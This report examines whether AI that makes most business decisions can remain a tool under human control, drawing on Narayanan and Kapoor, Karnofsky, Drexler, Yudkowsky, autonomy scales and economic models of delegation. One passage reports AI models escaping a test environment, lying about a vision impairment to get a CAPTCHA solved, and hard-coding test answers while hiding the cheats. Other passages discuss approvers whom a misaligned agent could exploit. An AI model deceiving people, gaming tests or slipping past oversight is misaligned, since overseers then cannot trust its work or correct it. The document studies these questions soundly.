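# Advanced AI as a Tool Under Human Control When It Makes Most Decisions

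## The claim and where it comes from

Artificial intelligence may come to make most of the decisions that people now make at work, from pricing and purchasing to what a company builds next. Some people argue that AI should remain a tool even then, with people setting its goals and limits and correcting or stopping it when needed. Some opponents argue that a system that makes most of the decisions is no longer a tool. Others doubt that people would really be in control, because a manager who always follows the AI's advice has little influence over the decisions.

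In this report, a tool is a system that people use for purposes they set and can withdraw, however much of the work it does. An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions over many steps without a person approving each one. A coding agent, for instance, can read a bug report, edit the program, run the tests and try again. Economists and lawyers use "agent" in an older sense, for someone who acts for a principal, the person or body that delegates the decision. A chief executive's principals are the shareholders, and a coding agent's principal is the programmer who sets it to work.

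Alignment is the degree to which a system pursues what the people it serves want. It differs from control. A bank can control a dishonest clerk with audits and a low signing limit, and it can leave an honest clerk unsupervised.

### Earlier versions of the idea

The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider gave an early version of the claim in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960). People would set the goals, frame the hypotheses and judge the results, and computers would do the routine work that prepares a decision. Licklider had tracked his own working time and found that about 85 percent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, by plotting graphs and hunting for information. He did not expect the partnership to last forever, because machines might one day outdo people at most kinds of thinking. He guessed that this could take ten years or five hundred.

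Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell, turned the idea into a safety proposal in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012). His example was Google Maps, which calculates and displays a route but leaves the driving to the user. He argued that a far more capable AI could work the same way. It would calculate which action best served a stated aim, show the answer with its reasons, and do nothing further. He called this "tool AI" and contrasted it with "agent AI", which carries out the action itself.

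In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a tool could still be dangerous. He pointed out that a general problem-solver has to search through possible solutions, and that a powerful enough search may find plans its users never intended and would not recognise as harmful. The search may also involve planning, such as working out how to obtain more computing power. Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, addressed a different worry in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), that advanced AI would have to be one general agent. He argued that developers could instead supply the same range of abilities through a large collection of services, each with a bounded task and limited resources, and that some of those services would build new ones.

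Licklider's idea of a partnership also has defenders in the AI industry today. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025) urge other AI researchers to build systems that do research with people, from the first idea to the experiment, rather than systems that improve themselves.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

The fullest recent statement of the claim is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, his co-author on the book *AI Snake Oil*. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published it in April 2025. They offer the title as a description of current AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a prescription for how people should treat it. They call a technology normal even if it transforms an economy, as electricity and the internet did, provided the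 change comes through the ordinary workings of firms, laws and habits.

The AI that Narayanan and Kapoor call a tool does much more than Karnofsky's. His example, Google Maps, leaves every action to the driver, whereas they expect systems that act, often without anyone checking first. They still say people "can and should remain in control of" AI, so they can't take control to mean that a person carries out each step.

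Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change work slowly. They separate inventing AI methods from building products, and both from the process in which people and organisations change how they work. Their main precedent is electrification. Factory owners gained little from electric power at first. The benefits came only after they had redesigned their factories around production lines, which took nearly 40 years from Edison's first central generating station. Narayanan and Kapoor expect particularly long delays where errors can be fatal. They cite a sepsis prediction tool from the company Epic, which seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for the condition. They also cite an August 2024 survey, which found that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5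 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about control is largely separate, and a reader can accept either argument without the other, as they explained in September 2025 in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology. They begin by conceding that AI capabilities will probably go on increasing indefinitely. The danger, they say, lies in power, meaning the ability to change one's environment. Researchers who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone can keep power away from a sufficiently capable system, so they concentrate on alignment, which means giving the system the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust alignment as a safeguard and think that people can keep dangerous amounts of power out of the systems' reach.

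Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people could manage this against a more capable machine because they would have AI too. Human ability has always included the use of tools, so the right comparison is between an AI system acting alone and people assisted by AI. They expect the system alone to clearly outperform assisted people at relatively few real-world tasks. They admit that chess is one of these, since the human in a human-and-computer team can hardly do better than defer to the computer. Their argument therefore depends heavily on how many business decisions resemble chess. They also forecast that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at predicting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interest.

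They also reject human-in-the-loop control, in which a person must approve each decision or action before it takes effect. They argue that it sacrifices most of the benefit of automation, so either the reviewer starts approving decisions without checking them or a less careful competitor wins. They favour methods such as audits, monitoring and automatic cut-offs, and they expect a growing share of human work to consist of specifying what AI systems should do and overseeing them. They think market forces would drive most of that change, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. The essay leaves out military AI and does not look beyond the world it describes.

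The position breaks down into four claims:

1. A system that makes most of the decisions in a firm or an economy can still be a tool.
2. People can keep control of such a system.
3. People should keep control of it.
4. Market forces will help them to do so.

A person can accept some of these claims and reject others. Someone might strongly want human control but expect competition to destroy it. Someone else might think control is quite feasible but that "tool" is the wrong word for something that runs a company.

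### The chief executive on paper

In the same month, Ajeya Cotra, then a senior adviser at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, challenged Narayanan's view with a hard case in an interview for the magazine *Asterisk*, published as *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025). She described companies that could compete only if they left high-level strategy to AI. The humans in charge would be "CEOs on paper", obliged to let AI make all their decisions because every other company did the same. She asked Narayanan whether he thought the world was going that way.

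"I think we're definitely headed for that world," Narayanan replied, but he was not sure it posed a safety risk. He compared it to the internet, which no company could now do without. He also expected the meaning of "running a company" to keep changing. Jobs are bundles of tasks, and as AI takes over some of them, people move to the ones it cannot yet do.

The internet is a weak comparison because a firm that depends on it still chooses its own strategy, while Cotra's executives have given that choice away. The point about shifting tasks is stronger, since a person who still has something to decide has some control over the outcome, but it fails if AI can make those decisions too. Cotra and Narayanan disagreed about whether anyone could usefully discuss that possibility, in which AI runs companies entirely. He thought a useful discussion was no more possible than for someone in the 1770s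 to predict electricity. She thought there was a good chance of such a transition within a few years, starting inside the AI companies, where outsiders would notice it late.

Narayanan described several kinds of evidence that would change his mind. If training on games and simulations carried over to open-ended real tasks, that would count heavily against his belief in slow progress. So would an agent that could reliably shop or plan a wedding, even if it were too slow and expensive to sell. A general-purpose assistant that worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026 would be "a big shift". Evidence that rising capabilities helped cyberattackers more than defenders would persuade him that there might be a level of capability at which to consider slowing AI development. Cotra then proposed looking at whether AI companies' own systems were quickly gaining deference across broad areas of work, acting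 as team leads, handling procurement and moving significant sums of money. Narayanan said that would be very strong evidence and would substantially change his views on much of what they had discussed.

### What the authors have written since

The September 2025 post in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology put the safety claim more boldly than the essay had. The authors wrote that achieving control without alignment is possible, does not seem especially hard, and needs no scientific breakthrough. But they acknowledged in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI developers achieved recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

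Critics have challenged the argument about safety. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, argues that *AI as Normal Technology* remains popular mainly because people would like it to be true. In May 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson called *AI as Normal Technology* one of the wisest pieces he had seen about AI. He accepted its account of the labour market but thought the risks serious enough to justify extraordinary government action. Kapoor and Narayanan answered him that month in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They conceded that slow adoption offers no protection against misuse, since an attacker does not have to reorganise a company before doing harm. They proposed spreading defences across society, and regarded attempts to keep capable models out of circulation as brittle because adversaries can catch up within months.

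In a July keynote to machine-learning researchers in Seoul, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan likened the knowledge worker of the future to a crane operator, saying that the machine does the heavy lifting "but the person still remains in control". His example was software engineering, where people decide what to build, write the code, deliver the product and answer for it. He said that writing and debugging code was originally perhaps a third of the work, and that AI was compressing only that part. He also reported that over roughly two years of new models, the accuracy of AI agents in his group's tests had risen sharply, while their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

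He sounded quite different on companies than he had the year before. He said a future in which AI owns and runs companies, and hires and fires people, was "already dystopian", whether or not the AI was aligned. He objected to the consequences for human dignity and democratic government, and he wanted policy to prevent them. The two statements are about different cases, since Cotra's executives still held their posts and nobody had suggested that AI owned the firm. But an executive who must accept every recommendation to stay in business will also hire and fire as the AI recommends. Apart from ownership, that company differs from the dystopian one only if the executive could refuse.

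### How much people delegate now

Companies have had mixed results with agents so far. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said that many companies that rushed to automate business processes are now running into the limits, the costs and even legal liability, as when an agent deletes production data. He argued that, for now, an agent can combine only two of three properties: being general-purpose, working where the stakes are high, and running without a person. Doctors have been slow to hand over judgment. *AI as Normal Technology* cites an American Medical Association survey in which about 12 percent reported asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, compared with 11 percent in 2023.

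Software developers report much bolder delegation. In May 2026 Google claimed that a few dozen agents had built an entire operating system from a single prompt, for $916.92. Kapoor, Narayanan and three co-authors examined the claim in *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?* They pointed out that the "single prompt" ran to many thousands of lines, that Google had not made clear what counted as human intervention, and that it had released neither the code nor the logs. They still took the run as further evidence that agents can work on certain kinds of task for very long periods with little or no help. A long run on one assigned task falls short of Cotra's test, in which AI systems would lead teams and move significant sums of money.

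Narayanan's group studied how far such delegation can go by giving AI agents a budget of a few thousand dollars and a machine-learning problem. Other scientists had worked on the problem for months, but their results were not yet online for the agents to copy. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (August 2026), which Narayanan and Kapoor list among their essays, presents the outcome. They describe this result, which rests on two case studies, as early evidence.

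## What makes something a tool, an agent or an independent decision-maker

People who argue about whether AI will remain a tool often mean different things by "tool", and "agent" is no clearer. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) surveyed the research and found no widely accepted definition, even among the companies that sell agents. OpenAI defines them as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic defines them as systems in which the language model directs its own steps and controls how it does the task. Neither definition covers who chose the task or whether that person could cancel it, and the dispute about control depends on both.

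### Karnofsky's distinction

According to *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Karnofsky first distinguished tools from agents in a 2011 exchange with the programmer Jaan Tallinn. As he described them, both kinds of system use data to calculate which action would most increase some quantity. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool only reports it, along with its likely intermediate effects and other actions that would also score well. He thought programmers could separate the calculation from the action in nearly all modern software, and so could leave the action out. IBM's Watson, for example, gave its answers aloud on the television quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could as easily have displayed its best candidates with a score for each.

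Karnofsky also argued that Google Maps has no reason to trick anybody, because it scores routes but is not trying to maximise anything by getting the driver to accept one. He wrote that describing such a program as "wanting" something was a category error. He expected the same of a far more capable tool. If better data would improve its answer, it would report which data to collect and why, and people would decide whether to collect it.

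Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Singularity Institute, the research group Karnofsky was criticising, responded in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). He argued that the difficulty lay in the AI's explanation of its recommendation, a step Karnofsky had treated as harmless. When a chess computer recommends moving a pawn, the full reason is a search through billions of sequences of moves. An advanced planner might recommend a DNA sequence whose protein would cure cancer, but no human could verify that the protein would fold as predicted, so the user would have to trust the plan.

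Programmers could require plans that users understand, but then the user's reaction becomes part of what the program optimises. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a reader. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program answers that the patient will certainly die soon, and the patient commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

Yudkowsky also argued that software normally acts without waiting for approval. Computers reallocate memory and cars apply stability control without asking, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. He said that in most cases, human advice takes too much time or effort to get, or adds too little.

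Those everyday examples pose a problem for Karnofsky's definition. A car's stability system acts without permission, yet nobody thinks the car has escaped human control, so something can act without permission and still be a tool. The chess and cancer examples pose the opposite problem, because a system that only gives advice can leave its user with little to do except agree.

### Four questions

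"Who acts?" is one of four questions that the word "tool" runs together:

1. Who carries out the action, the system or a person?
2. Who sets the objective?
3. Does the system have aims of its own, apart from the objective people gave it?
4. Can people withdraw the task, in practice as well as on paper?

Pursuing an objective that people set is different from having aims of one's own, though the two may look the same. *What exactly is the difference between a "tool" and an "agent"*, a post on the forum LessWrong, asks how a tool ordered to reach a goal differs from an agent programmed with that same goal. There may be no difference to find while the goal stays fixed, but one appears when people change it. A system with no aims of its own switches to the new goal, while one that has them keeps pursuing something nobody assigned. For example, an employee given a sales target may also want a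 promotion, and will still want it when the target changes.

Whether a system is a tool depends on who sets its objective and whether people can withdraw the task. Whether it is an agent depends only on who acts, so an AI agent can also be a tool. A system is an independent decision-maker only if it sets or reinterprets its own objectives and people cannot in practice overrule its decisions.

Some systems fall in between. A computer worm has no aims of its own and spreads for a purpose its author chose, but the author can't call it back from other people's machines. It is no longer a tool, but it isn't a decision-maker in any interesting sense either. A system might also acquire aims of its own while people can still shut it down. They could keep using it, much as a company employs someone with private ambitions, but they would be relying heavily on their ability to shut it down.

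Five familiar cases show how the answers vary.

| Case | Who acts | Who sets the objective | Aims of its own | Can people withdraw the task? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route planner | The driver | The driver | No | Yes, by ignoring the route |
| Autopilot | The system | The pilots | No | Yes, by disconnecting it |
| Trading program | The system | The firm | No | Yes, but not the trades already made |
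| Hired manager | The manager | The owners, in broad terms | Yes | Yes, by dismissal |
| Adviser whose plan a company always follows | The company's staff | The company, at least at first | Not necessarily | Only if the company could manage without the plan |

Karnofsky's test classifies the route planner as a tool and the autopilot as an agent, because only the autopilot flies the plane. By the definitions above, both are tools. The trading program is also a tool, but a less clear case, because it trades too fast for a trader to decide on each order. The trader can only decide whether to let it keep running, so human control depends on stopping it before the losses become ruinous.

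The hired manager differs from the trading program mainly in having aims. Managers want pay, reputation and a career, and owners write contracts with those aims in mind. People also refuse to call a manager a tool because a manager is a person, a moral reason that doesn't follow from any of the four answers.

The adviser is the hardest case to classify. By Karnofsky's test it is purely a tool, because it never acts. A company that follows every plan because the plans have worked can still reject the next one. But suppose the company has dismissed its own strategists, or would go bankrupt within a year if it refused. Suppose also that its directors no longer specify what they want and only ask what to do next, leaving the adviser to judge what is in the company's interests. The adviser would then meet both conditions for an independent decision-maker without ever acting. It would have real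 authority over the outcome, even though the directors kept the formal authority to refuse.

### What the published scales measure

Several researchers have tried to replace the choice between "tool" and "agent" with a scale. Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, presented one to the American Economic Association. The stages in Korinek (2026), in *AI and the Economics of Decision-Making*, follow the way people and AI divide up a decision:

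- **Calculator.** The AI computes and a person decides, as with a spreadsheet.
- **Adviser.** The AI recommends and a person approves. Korinek's examples are credit scoring and search ranking.
- **Delegated agent.** People set the objectives and the AI decides, as in algorithmic trading and the pricing of advertisements.
- **Autonomous actor.** The AI interprets or sets the objectives. Korinek's examples here are tentative: "Frontier AI systems, AGI?"

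Korinek thinks that economies are moving rapidly from advice to delegation, and that economists have barely begun to study anything beyond advice. His stages bear closely on the dispute about control because they track who sets the objective. However, interpreting an objective is very different from setting one. Any manager told to "increase profits" has to interpret the instruction before acting on it. An AI that did so sensibly, under an owner who could correct it in a minute, would count as an autonomous actor on Korinek's scale, which doesn't measure whether people can withdraw the task. He also reserves the word "tool" for the calculator, so a trading program that Narayanan and Kapoor would call a tool is already two stages beyond a tool on his scale.

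*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without user involvement, and names five levels after what the user does. It illustrates all five with one request, for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022, and keeps the model and its software the same throughout.

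At the lowest level the user is an operator, who does the research while the agent suggests search terms and completes lines of code. A collaborator edits the agent's plan, divides up the tasks and can take over any of them. A consultant comments on the plan and gives directions along the way, but can't take over. The agent contacts an approver only when it gets stuck, needs a password or reaches a step that requires a signature. An observer can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

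The model never changes in this example, so autonomy seems to be something developers choose, as Feng and colleagues argue. They also separate autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent that can use only a calculator has little agency, but it is highly autonomous if it runs all day unsupervised. This distinction supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument because it means a more capable system need not be less supervised.

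The levels are less distinct in use than in design. Feng and colleagues worry that bored approvers will sign without reading, and that a misaligned agent could exploit this to gain more freedom. They also point out that if a user's approval is a formality, an agent that needs it to earn money poses similar risks to one that can earn money alone. Users may not know which role they have. Lassiter and Bent cite a 2026 study in which some people misunderstood when they had to take over from an agent.

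For an economy run largely by AI, the bigger gap is that Feng and colleagues define a user as whoever issues the initial request, human or AI. An agent at the lowest level of autonomy, which does nothing without instructions, might therefore take all its instructions from another AI. In a firm where agents direct other agents, rating every agent at a low level would not show that any person directs the firm.

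Reuth Mirsky, a computer scientist at Tufts University, adapted her scale from the levels of autonomy for self-driving vehicles. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, gives an example for each level:

- **L0, no autonomy:** a factory arm repeats its movements even if the part is missing.
- **L1, support:** a grammar checker suggests corrections.
- **L2, occasional autonomy:** a robot vacuum cleans a room but needs help with new obstacles.
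- **L3, limited autonomy:** a surgical robot stitches a wound and calls the surgeon if there is unexpected bleeding.
- **L4, full autonomy under constraints:** a warehouse robot manages stock inside a fence, and supervisors can override it.
- **L5, full autonomy:** a digital agronomist decides when to plant, water and harvest, and deals directly with machinery and suppliers, without requiring human oversight.

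Mirsky wants AI teammates that sometimes disobey, as a guide dog does when it refuses to lead its handler into traffic. She therefore assumes that every system above L0 has a "persistent mission", a standing goal that can outrank an immediate order. This complicates the question of whether "people" can withdraw a task, because the dog's trainers set its mission and the handler can't cancel it. A company that rents an AI system from a developer could likewise be unable to cancel a mission the developer set.

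In Mirsky's account, disobedience at L4 means breaking a constraint, as when the warehouse robot leaves its fenced area to carry explosives away from a fire. An L5 system has no orders to disobey, so it could disobey only by rejecting its mission. That would be much closer to independent decision-making than L5 is, because the L5 agronomist revises its strategies but keeps its mission, and a system that doesn't require oversight may still have an owner who can turn it off.

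Mirsky's levels are also a poor guide to how much harm a system could do. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, including Mirsky, 2026) applied the scale to agents that could send email, manage files and run commands on a computer. It put them at L2, the same level as the robot vacuum, because they acted on their own but couldn't reliably recognise when a task was beyond them and hand it back to their owner. So an agent can get a low rating because it doesn't know when to stop, and that failing could do harm if the agent has access to a company's files. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) avoids this problem by rating autonomy separately from efficacy, goal complexity and generality. An email agent and a robot vacuum could then have the same autonomy rating but very different ratings on the other three.

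### A role that people assign or a property that systems lose

Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is partly about how people should treat AI. On this reading, "tool" names a role, like "employee" or "tenant", that AI has in relation to people. The role ends when people can no longer set the system's purposes or withdraw them, not simply because the system becomes more capable.

The AI services in Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* have a clearly defined role because each is limited in its results, resources and time, according to LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)*. His example of a safe service that might become superintelligent is language translation. A translator can know a great deal about the world and still have only a narrow task. In his scheme, agents are one class of product among many. He argued that even high-level design breaks down into subtasks that don't resemble the work of an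 agent.

Drexler's scheme also addresses Yudkowsky's worry about manipulative advice. Developers could optimise a plan for the results it would have if the client adopted it, without rewarding the system for getting the client to adopt it. Training would therefore not reward manipulation. Drexler conceded that competition might still favour systems with "perversely appealing messages", and that the conditions for avoiding agent-like behaviour needed further study.

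AI development since 2019 has tested Drexler's picture. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, written more than four years after his report, argues that the report neglected foundation models, the large general models that developers adapt to many different jobs. The report had given its critic the impression that developers would train a separate model from scratch for each task. After four years, Drexler thought his abstract model still fitted reality quite well, although language models had diverged far from anything he had anticipated. He has a point, since a company can give a general model a bounded job. But the bounds then come from the permissions, budget and deadline that people impose, and the model could do much more if someone relaxed them.

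The computer scientist Boaz Barak separated intelligence from agency in *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"* (2023). A person driving a forklift can lift more than a champion weightlifter, and Barak would credit that strength to the person and machine together. He argued that intelligence could work the same way. Developers train a language model mainly to continue a sequence, and almost any problem fits that form. Such a model could become extremely good at solving problems without being an agent, and a human or artificial agent could then use it.

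Barak did not claim that people would always be in the loop or that agents would be useless. He imagined a stock-trading agent built on GPT-4, then a leading model. The predictor accounted for 99.9 percent of the computing, and a small amount of further training and prompting turned it into an agent. Many agents with competing objectives could share the same predictor. He thought this made a world of many rival systems more likely than one dominated by a single system, though not necessarily safer.

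A reader replied to Barak that training a network to accomplish varied and difficult tasks produces intelligence and agency together. That reply has become stronger since 2023, because developers now rely much more on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects to a similar argument by Narayanan and Kapoor, who compare AI with people assisted by AI. If the comparison is always with a person plus the machine, every improvement in the machine counts as an improvement in the person, however little the person contributes. It is fair to credit the driver of a real forklift this way, because the driver decides where the load goes, but much less fair to credit a board of directors with the strategy when it accepts every plan.

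Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares think that "tool" describes a property that capable systems lose. In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers grow a model's behaviour through training, which reinforces whatever succeeds, rather than writing it line by line. Longer and harder tasks demand more initiative, so training that makes systems more effective also tends to make them more driven, and wanting a docile tool isn't enough to get one.

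Yudkowsky and Soares write that when a screwdriver can plan its way out of the toolbox, it may be time to stop calling it "just a tool", and they give examples from AI models. OpenAI's o1 broke out of its test environment to fix a test that wasn't working. GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment when it needed a human to solve a CAPTCHA, the puzzle websites use to keep out bots. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, sometimes made its programs pass tests by writing the expected answers into them, and users reported that it hid some of these cheats in other files.

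In the o1 and GPT-4 cases, the models used surprising means to pursue goals that people had assigned. The Claude case is better evidence of a model pursuing an objective nobody chose, because the users wanted working programs and the model had learned to make tests pass. Still, users noticed, and Anthropic could retrain or replace the model. The examples therefore show that developers can fail to instil the objective they intended, but not that people lost the power to withdraw the task.

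Narayanan and Kapoor could accept all these examples, since they already distrust alignment as a safeguard. They disagree with Yudkowsky and Soares about whether people can still stop a much more capable system that has acquired aims they didn't intend. No definition will settle that disagreement, but using "tool" as the name of a role has a practical advantage. People can check whether they still set a system's objective and can still stop it, but they would have much more trouble establishing how "driven" it is.

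### The moral objection

A different objection grants that people could use a very capable AI as a tool and denies that they would have the right to. It goes like this:

1. To make most of the decisions in a large company, an AI would need to think with roughly the range and flexibility of a human executive.
2. A system that could think like that might well be conscious.
3. Nobody may use a conscious being as a mere tool.
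4. So people may have no right to use an AI that runs a large company as a mere tool.

Arguments that a thinking machine would also be conscious usually rely on functionalism, the theory that something is a mental state because of the part it plays in a system, whatever the system is made of. If an executive is conscious because of how her brain works, a machine that worked in the same way would be conscious too. In a 2020 survey of English-speaking philosophers, 33 percent accepted or leaned towards functionalism, a larger share than for any other theory of consciousness.

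The ban on using a conscious being as a mere tool resembles Immanuel Kant's rule that people must never treat humanity merely as a means. But Kant had rational beings in mind, and extending his rule to all conscious beings goes beyond what he claimed. Many people think it is permissible to keep a sheepdog, even though they believe that animals are conscious and that their suffering matters.

One reply is that AI could mostly run a company without any single system thinking like an executive. The company might give pricing to one AI, hiring to another and logistics to a third, which applies Drexler's picture to management. This works if strategy can be divided in the same way, but the arrangement looks less likely now that companies tend to build their specialised systems on the same few general models.

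A more basic reply is that competence doesn't imply consciousness. People once thought that chess at the highest level required something special about the human mind, and when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, the usual response was that the machine had won by brute force. Running a company might not require anything special about the human mind either. Functionalists can accept this reply too, because their theory concerns the process behind a decision, and two very different processes can produce the same decision. In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025), Drexler observes that every intelligence people knew before AI came from biological evolution, and that this has shaped their intuitions about intelligence. He is writing about wants, but the warning applies equally to experience, because competence and feeling may go together in animals for reasons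 that don't apply to machines.

This doubt doesn't justify certainty that a capable machine feels nothing. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues used scientific theories of consciousness to derive a list of features to look for in AI systems, assuming that the right kind of computation is enough for consciousness. They concluded that no AI system of the time was a strong candidate, but they saw no obvious technical barrier to building one with the features on their list. The objection is only that such a system *might* be conscious, and it still holds. It is a weak reason to stop using today's software, but a good reason to investigate before companies depend on AI systems too heavily for anyone to switch them off.

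Other replies focus on the word "mere". Companies use their employees, which is not wrong if the employees agreed to the work, are paid and can leave. Employers, parents and courts all restrict what conscious beings may do. Control alone is therefore not wrong, and a conscious AI might work under human direction on acceptable terms, whether or not the law made it a person or let it own property. But control over AI includes shutting a system down and rewriting its aims, which no employer may do to an employee. If the system were conscious, the moral objection would be to people's power to withdraw the task from it, yet the system is a tool only if people have that power.

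In *We must build AI for people; not to be a person* (August 2025), Mustafa Suleyman, chief executive of Microsoft AI, urged developers to design AI without the outward signs of consciousness. He saw no evidence of consciousness in current systems, but he feared that "seemingly conscious AI" would imitate those signs so well that people would campaign for its rights and welfare. He thought that developers could build it within two or three years, using methods that already existed or soon would.

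Suleyman's list of what would make an AI seem conscious includes memory, planning and the freedom to act, all of which a system would need to run a company. It would not need an emotional personality or a habit of talking about its feelings, so companies could leave those out and lose little. Doing so would probably reduce the number of people who wrongly believe that a machine is conscious. But if a future system really were conscious, leaving them out would also remove much of the evidence that might have led anyone to suspect it.

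## Who decides when the machine's choice is almost always accepted

Directors who accept every plan from an AI adviser keep the right to refuse the next one. Economists have long studied how much control such a right gives, because people at the top of large organisations have always approved plans they had no time to examine. The standard treatment, *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997), separates formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Aghion and Tirole observe that a country's president has real control over only a small number of the executive branch's decisions.

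In their model, a principal hires an agent to look for a project. The candidates all look alike at first, and at least one would be a costly mistake, so neither wants to pick blindly. Both put effort into learning what the projects are worth. The principal learns everything with probability *E* and otherwise nothing, and the agent does so with probability *e*. If the principal is informed, she picks her own favourite. If only the agent is informed, she accepts his recommendation, because it will probably suit her fairly well and her own guess could be much worse. He then has real authority, even though she could have overruled him.

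The principal's expected payoff is

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB* − the cost of her effort,

where *B* is the value to her of her favourite project, and *α* is the share of that value she can expect from the agent's favourite. Suppose a manager properly studies 5 percent of the decisions that reach her, and an AI finds a workable plan 98 percent of the time. Suppose also that its plans give her 90 percent of what her own favourites would. The AI then settles about 93 percent of the decisions and the manager settles 5 percent, while in the rest nothing happens. Before the cost of her effort, she gets about 89 percent of the value she would get by studying everything.

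The formula also explains why she studies so little. When she studies, she gains *B* but gives up the *eαB* she could have expected from agreeing. Her net gain is (1 − *eα*)*B*, which is only 12 percent of *B* in this example. With a poor adviser, for whom *e* and *α* were both 0.5, it would be 75 percent. A better AI therefore gives even a conscientious manager less reason to check it. Supervisors also tend to stop watching reliable machines, which reduces checking further.

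Aghion and Tirole list other conditions that shift real authority to subordinates, including urgent decisions, a superior with too much to supervise, and several superiors who must all agree before anyone intervenes. An AI that proposes thousands of actions an hour creates both urgency and overload. One of Aghion and Tirole's main reasons for giving up formal authority as well is that a subordinate will look harder for good projects if his boss can't overrule him. This hardly applies to a machine, because a program doesn't search less thoroughly when somebody may reject the result. A company therefore gains little in this respect by giving up its right to refuse the AI's proposals.

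A high acceptance rate is hard to interpret. A manager who accepts 99 proposals out of 100 may have studied them all and agreed with 99, or she may have studied only one. Her influence depends on what she would have done with a bad proposal, which the acceptance rate doesn't show.

### Why counting decisions misleads

Saying that AI makes "most of the decisions" counts every decision equally. Imagine a supermarket chain whose pricing system sets 50,000 prices every night. Its owners decide only that the system should try to keep customers for years rather than make the most money this month, and that decision changes nearly all of the prices. The owners made just one of the 50,001 decisions, but they may have had more influence over the prices than the system did.

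Suppose an AI reduces forty bids for a contract to three, and an official chooses among the three. The official formally made the decision, but the AI excluded 37 bids, and unless the official reads some of them, he will never know whether the best one was among them.

*Does the human still make the decision?* (benjosaur) gives a more realistic example, from a blogger who builds AI tools in government. He works under a legal rule that nobody may delegate decision-making to AI. When a government consults the public on a proposed law, civil servants may have to read a very large number of replies and label each one by theme. A long reply may support several readings, and choosing its main themes means judging what matters in it, even though the task looks clerical and is an obvious candidate for automation. Ministers then decide based on those themes, so the labelling has already limited what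 they will regard as a reasonable response. If AI does the labelling, the ministers still decide, but the AI has helped to set the range of options they consider.

Automating a step takes no influence away from people when there is only one right thing to do, as when a program forwards a report that must always go to a certain inbox. Automating summaries can take influence away, because two accurate summaries can lean in different directions. benjosaur also concedes that a different final policy would not prove that people had lost influence, since two teams of officials might well have disagreed too. A change in the overall distribution of outcomes would be better evidence.

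Ministers have always relied on other people's summaries instead of reading thousands of letters themselves. However, different officials have different blind spots, and some of these cancel out. If every department uses the same model, its blind spots will skew every consultation in the same direction, and officials may not have read enough of the replies to notice.

### When limits work better than approval

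People who can't judge each decision can still rule some decisions out in advance. Bengt Holmström analysed this approach in *On the Theory of Delegation* (1984). A principal who knows less than the agent chooses a set of permitted actions, and the agent picks freely from that set. In *Optimal Delegation* (2008), Ricardo Alonso and Niko Matouschek worked out which set is best for the principal, and in simple cases it is set by just a ceiling or a floor on the agent's choice.

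Suppose a company has to decide how much to spend on a new warehouse. The right amount is equally likely to be anywhere on a scale from 0 to 1, and only the company's AI knows it. The AI prefers to spend a fixed quantity *b* more than the right amount, perhaps because its training rewarded growth. The company's loss is the square of the difference between what it spends and the right amount, so doubling the error quadruples the loss.

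If people decide without the AI, their best choice is 0.5, and their average loss is 1/12, or about 0.083. If the AI decides freely, it always overspends by *b*, and the loss is *b*². (This assumes that it may go above 1.)

The company could also let the AI decide but set a ceiling of 1 − *b*. When the right amount is below 1 − 2*b*, the AI still overspends by *b* and the company loses *b*² as before, which contributes *b*²(1 − 2*b*) to the average loss. When the right amount is higher, the AI spends 1 − *b*. The error then ranges evenly from *b* too much to *b* too little, which contributes 2*b*³/3. The total is *b*² − 4*b*³/3, which is less than the loss from free delegation. No other ceiling does better, because 1 − *b* is the average of the right amounts in the cases where the ceiling limits spending.

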